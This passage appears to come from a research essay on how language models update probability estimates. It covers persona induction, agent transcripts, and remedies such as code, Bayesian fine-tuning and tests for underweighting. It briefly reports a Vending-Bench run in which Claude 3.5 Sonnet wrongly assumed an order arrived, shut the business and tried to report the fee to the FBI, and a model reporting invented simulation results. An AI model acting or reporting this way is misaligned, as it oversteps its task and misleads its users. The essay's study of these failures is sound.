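A few facts can also change how a model identifies itself. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), gave Llama-3.3-70B a series of questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life. The answers were true and harmless, and did not name him. One, for example, gave the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace and similar details.

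With about six facts, half of the answers identified the speaker as Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. Answers to unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, also became less like a normal assistant's. The effect appeared with some other well-known characters, but not with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, even with 90 examples.

Six facts are usually not enough, however. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on the same model with 15 other personas, from Charles Darwin to an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. On average, six facts produced the persona in 10% of answers, and 32 facts did so in 50%. With 32 facts, some famous figures reached 80% to 100%, while some obscure ones stayed at 0%.

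A sudden change after a few facts may look like overweighting, but Bayes' rule can produce the same curve. If the facts are independent and each is *r* times as probable in a text about Hitler as in other texts, then

log odds after k facts = log prior odds + k × log r

If *r* is 10 and the prior odds are 1:1,000,000, six facts bring the odds to 1:1, and ten bring them to 10,000:1. A human reader would probably also go quickly from having no idea whom the answers described to being nearly certain.

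The facts are strong evidence about whom the text describes but no evidence that the system producing the next answer is that person. After a series of such questions and answers, the most natural continuation of "What is your name?" is "Adolf Hitler", so a model can give this answer by correctly predicting the text, without concluding anything false about itself.

Several observations support this interpretation. When one reader put the questions and answers into a single user message, with 15 facts, the same model described the person in the third person instead of adopting the role. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen similar behaviour and that persona changes from context alone are largely role-play. But they don't think role-play explains everything, because some answers they had seen showed no sign that the model was knowingly imitating anyone.

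Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe on the model's internals to separate true statements from false ones. They tested false claims that the historical figure would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. Facts in the context changed what the model said, but the probe's scores for these claims didn't move to the level of true statements. Even models fine-tuned on 300 answers in character defended such claims only 14% of the time when challenged, compared with 65% for claims that were accepted then and are still true. The probe might measure how plausible a claim sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, but the challenge test doesn't depend on the probe.

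Persona changes are therefore poor evidence that models overweight episodes when they judge their own situation. A better test could follow the biographical facts with a request to drop any role and state what kind of system is answering. If the answer is then an AI assistant, the earlier answers probably just continued the text. If the answer is still a man born in Austria, the facts have affected more than the role.

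### What striking transcripts can show

Long runs give agents many chances to draw conclusions about their tools and their own abilities. *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* (PC Gamer, 2025) describes a user who left Gemini to fix a compiler bug. After repeated failures, the model called itself "an absolute fool". It made more than 20 further attempts, blamed its own brain for the bug, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

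An agent that inferred from one difficult bug that it is incompetent would clearly be overweighting that episode. Suppose an agent has completed 206 of 240 earlier tasks and then fails 25 times to fix the same bug. The attempts share a cause, so they count as roughly one failed task, and the agent's estimated success rate on tasks should fall from 85.5% to 85.2%. If it counted them as 25 independent failures, the estimate would fall to 77.5%, which still wouldn't suggest incompetence.

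But we can't tell from the transcript what success rate Gemini would have estimated. Google's product lead, Logan Kilpatrick, called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug". The 86 repetitions fit this explanation well, because once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, a model's tendency to copy earlier text makes it more likely to appear again. Gemini may also have been imitating frustrated programmers in its training data when it expressed despair. In either case, it could have written these lines without estimating its own ability.

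In *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, models manage a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, later decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Its conclusions went far beyond the evidence, and the example shows how one local error can shape a long run. Asking the model for probabilities along the way would have shown much more clearly where its judgement went wrong.

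A few striking transcripts also can't show how common such errors are, because people share the strangest runs and ignore the thousands in which an agent tries again and carries on. If 1 run in 100,000 ended in such an error and users started 10 million runs a month, about 100 of these transcripts would be produced every month, enough to make a rare fault look typical. To measure the rate, a tester would have to draw runs at random and pause each after a tool failure. The tester could then ask the agent to estimate the chance that the next call will work and the tool's long-run success rate. The second estimate should hardly change if the tool has a long record of successes.

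## Choosing a remedy

Suppose a test shows that an agent's estimate of a tool's success rate falls by six percentage points after one failure, when it should barely move. A developer can make the agent calculate its estimate, change the text it reads, or train the model. Calculation takes extra time and tokens on every question. Changing the text takes little time or compute, but someone has to know what is wrong with it. Training takes a lot of compute and requires access to the model's parameters and a supply of good example answers.

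### Reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on calculation. In one task, a model has to identify an invented protein. The prompt lists eight candidates, their starting probabilities, and the probability of each experimental result for each candidate. The model chooses an experiment, reads the result, updates its probabilities and repeats this up to six times. In the other task, the model has to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions.

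With reasoning mode off, all five open models departed from Bayes' rule in both tasks. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal observer's. The ideal observer chose its own experiments and updated exactly.

These errors were sometimes underreactions. In a smaller example with four equally probable proteins, one result practically ruled out two of them and was 29 times as probable for the third as for the fourth. The correct probabilities for the third and fourth were therefore 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7%, as if the result were only 1.8 times as probable for the third. With reasoning, it got the exact answer.

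With reasoning turned on, the three models that support it came very close to the exact probabilities in the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B was as successful as the ideal observer. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips and answers that hit the length limit. Gemma also stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions in the animal game. But models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens, which would use a lot of compute in an agent that updates its estimates after every step.

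A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula, so the model has to approximate the answer by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities in one example.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
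| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning only, the model correctly identified the need for a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it simplified the problem and wrongly ruled out two proteins. Ruling them out was a serious error because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. When it could run code, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. Because a model may invent results, a developer who relies on this remedy should check that the program actually ran.

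Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities for future events were consistent, for example whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, the answers usually conflicted. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers conflicted in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one. An agent that works over many sessions should therefore save its evidence, such as "206 successes in 240 runs", and not just an estimate of "about 85%".

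The main limitation is that the prompt in the protein task supplies the prior and the information needed to calculate the likelihoods, which real questions rarely do. An agent that reads five reports of a tool failure must decide whether they describe one failure or five. If the tool had succeeded in 6 of 8 earlier runs, a correct calculation gives an estimated success rate of 64% for one failure and 47% for five. Code can do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong answer if the agent counts repeated reports of one failure as separate failures.

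Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that errors appear when models have to make more of these choices themselves. They showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors given enough reasoning. With five features, Gemini's and Claude's estimates were sometimes wrong. Under the true rule, the probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so. The errors shrank when the researchers scored the answers against a different rule that also fitted the data, so the models may have calculated well from a different assumption.

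A correct estimate doesn't guarantee a good decision either. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and the loss from each kind of mistake, it chose the better option reliably with reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without it. If an agent has to choose between tools, a tester should check its choices as well as its estimates.

### Where extra reasoning helps less

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found that reasoning did not reliably reduce bias on 30 management questions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The questions covered six biases, and each came with and without text meant to bias the answer. The reasoning version was not less affected than its counterpart in any of the four model families, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. The average anchoring score was 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0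 means no effect.

However, the study varied the amount of reasoning less than its settings suggest. Kraishan raised the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5's average use rose only from 437 to 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting. The other two reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. The results therefore can't show what would happen if these models reasoned for eight times as long.

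Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the anchoring effect on all five anchoring questions, but by an average of only 0.015, less than a tenth of its size. With so few questions, the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

Reasoning models did better in a study of price negotiations by Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* One model played the seller and another the buyer. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target. The buyer scored 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered this score.

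| Buyer | Reasoning model? | Loss if not told about the tactic | Loss if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | No | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Yes | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, which is built from Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. o1 lost less than GPT-4o only when it was told about the tactic. All four models are old. The losses also aren't a pure measure of anchoring, because an opening price is some evidence of what a seller will accept, and the instruction may have made the seller bargain harder throughout.

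Reasoning may help mainly when a model has something to check its answer against, which would explain the different results. In the protein task it can calculate a definite answer, and in a negotiation it can compare each offer with its target price. A question about whether a product will sell may offer neither, so the model can reason at length without finding grounds to reject an irrelevant number. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that an easy improvement would be to give the model a log or a base rate to calculate from instead of just telling it to think harder.

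### Training on a Bayesian program's answers

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer a simulated user's hidden preferences about flight price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. A Bayesian program starts with 624 equally probable sets of preferences and updates their probabilities after each of the user's choices.

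The researchers trained one version of each model on the user's choices and another on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy on new flights after five rounds. The program scored 81%, and random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
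| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

One likely reason imperfect recommendations teach better is that nobody can know a user's preferences after a single choice. Training on the correct answer rewards a model for matching something the evidence doesn't yet show, while the program's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far.

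This training mainly corrected a failure to learn from evidence, since the untrained models barely improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option. These results therefore don't show whether the same training would stop a model from overreacting to a single failure.

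Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined how the training changed Gemma. The version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure. This is encouraging, but the untrained model was close to guessing, so the study doesn't show that training removed a recency effect.

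The researchers then estimated the user's preferences from each model's internal activations and calculated the best flight from those estimates. For the model trained on the program's recommendations, this raised agreement only slightly, from the model's own 84% to 86%. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. The first model therefore seems to use nearly all the information these estimates capture, while the second seems to leave some unused.

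### Does training carry over to new tasks?

Qiu and colleagues report that their trained models also improved at recommending hotels and at shopping for real products online. Like the flight task, both involve inferring a user's preferences from a series of choices.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses informative questions and updates its beliefs after each answer. This raised the success rate on puzzles about hidden electronic circuits from 0% to 93%, and cut the average number of attempts in a word-guessing game from 32 to 3.4. But the skill mostly failed to carry over to a type of task they had left out of the training. Fine-tuning also nearly removed overreaction in the earlier forecasting game, but the researchers tested it only on similar data.

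Training can also improve a model's estimates without improving its decisions much. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train Qwen3-8B on tables of cases, weather reports and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved them but often did much less for the decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved those but hardly changed the probabilities. Rewarding each on separate examples improved both, whether the researchers asked for the probability and the decision together or in separate conversations.

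Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of these studies trained a model on tool failures. Training is therefore most promising for a company that often faces the same kind of question and can generate good answers to it. For an occasional question about a log, writing a short program takes less work, and the result is easier to check.

### Asking for several estimates

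Asking for five estimates and averaging them takes less compute than training, but the effect varies widely between models. In Jhang's test with random numbers, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang also told models that an event had happened and asked how probable it was, so the right answer was 100%. Here, the five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

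Asking for weights seems to cause much of the harm. On problems with an exact Bayesian answer, asking for five estimates with weights gave an average error 2.75 points higher than asking for five without them. Once a model had supplied weights, the errors of the weighted and unweighted averages differed by only about 0.05 points.

Running the same prompt several times and averaging the answers is safer, but it only reduces random variation. If a model lowers its estimate by six points too much every time, the average will also be six points too low.

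### Which remedy to try first

The table's evidence column combines the studies above with those in earlier sections. The last column gives a case where the remedy could make a model ignore real evidence.

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Evidence that it works | Check for the opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores sample size | Have it write out the counts and calculate, using code for long logs | Strong when the prompt contains the relevant facts; weak when the model has to guess them | Give it a large new batch of results that contradicts a short record |
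| Recent events count for too much | State whether the rate can change, and calculate from the whole log | Moderate; calculation works well on coin tosses, and fine-tuning works on similar data, but warnings help little | Include a tool that has really stopped working |
| Irrelevant numbers move the estimate | Remove them before the model reads the text | Strong if someone knows that they are irrelevant; weak for restating them, and mixed for extra reasoning | Include a relevant number from a reliable source |
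| Copies count as separate events | Label the origin of each record and tell the model to group records by origin | Moderate; grouping worked in a few medical examples, and strong models handle stated correlations almost exactly | Include several independent reports that agree |
| Lucky or unlucky outcomes become lessons | Use the same lesson-writing prompt after successes and failures, and allow "no change needed" | Moderate; it helped on average in one study of 11 models, but not with every model | Include a failure that a bad decision caused |

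Removing an anchor works because a number that isn't in the prompt can't affect the answer. But a program that strips numbers from an agent's logs might also delete counts the agent needs.

### Testing for underweighting

A remedy can overcorrect. For example, the note about reprints led Gemini 2.5 Pro to discount the whole story, not just the extra copies. Similarly, if a developer told an agent to ignore isolated failures, the agent might keep using a broken tool.

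Kraishan's results are another reason to test in both directions. People often choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. All seven models were also sensitive to this wording, but their answers moved in the opposite direction from people's, so a test for only the human error would have missed the effect. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected, though the study can't establish this.

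The earlier test with 240 runs is poor at detecting underweighting, so a tester should add a case in which the estimate ought to move a long way:

1. State that a tool has succeeded in 6 of 8 runs, that runs are independent, and that the success rate never changes. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is 70%.
2. Add ten more runs, reported in full, with 2 successes and 8 failures. The estimate should fall to 9/20, or 45%.
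3. Run both this test and the one with 240 runs, with and without the remedy.
4. Repeat the short-record test with 10 successes in the ten new runs, which should raise the estimate to 85%. This shows whether the model also underweights good news.

The results might look like this. **The changes in the last three columns are invented.**

| Test | Correct change | No remedy | Warning not to overreact | Written calculation |
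|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure after 240 runs | −0.4 points | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Eight failures in ten runs, after a record of 8 | −25 points | −27 | −11 | −25 |

The first test alone would suggest that the warning worked, but the second shows that it made the model give too little weight to strong evidence. A fall from 70% to 59% would be correct if the first estimate deserved as much weight as about 35 observations, but it deserved the weight of only 10, including the prior. The written calculation passes both tests, so it is the better remedy in this example, even though it takes more computation.
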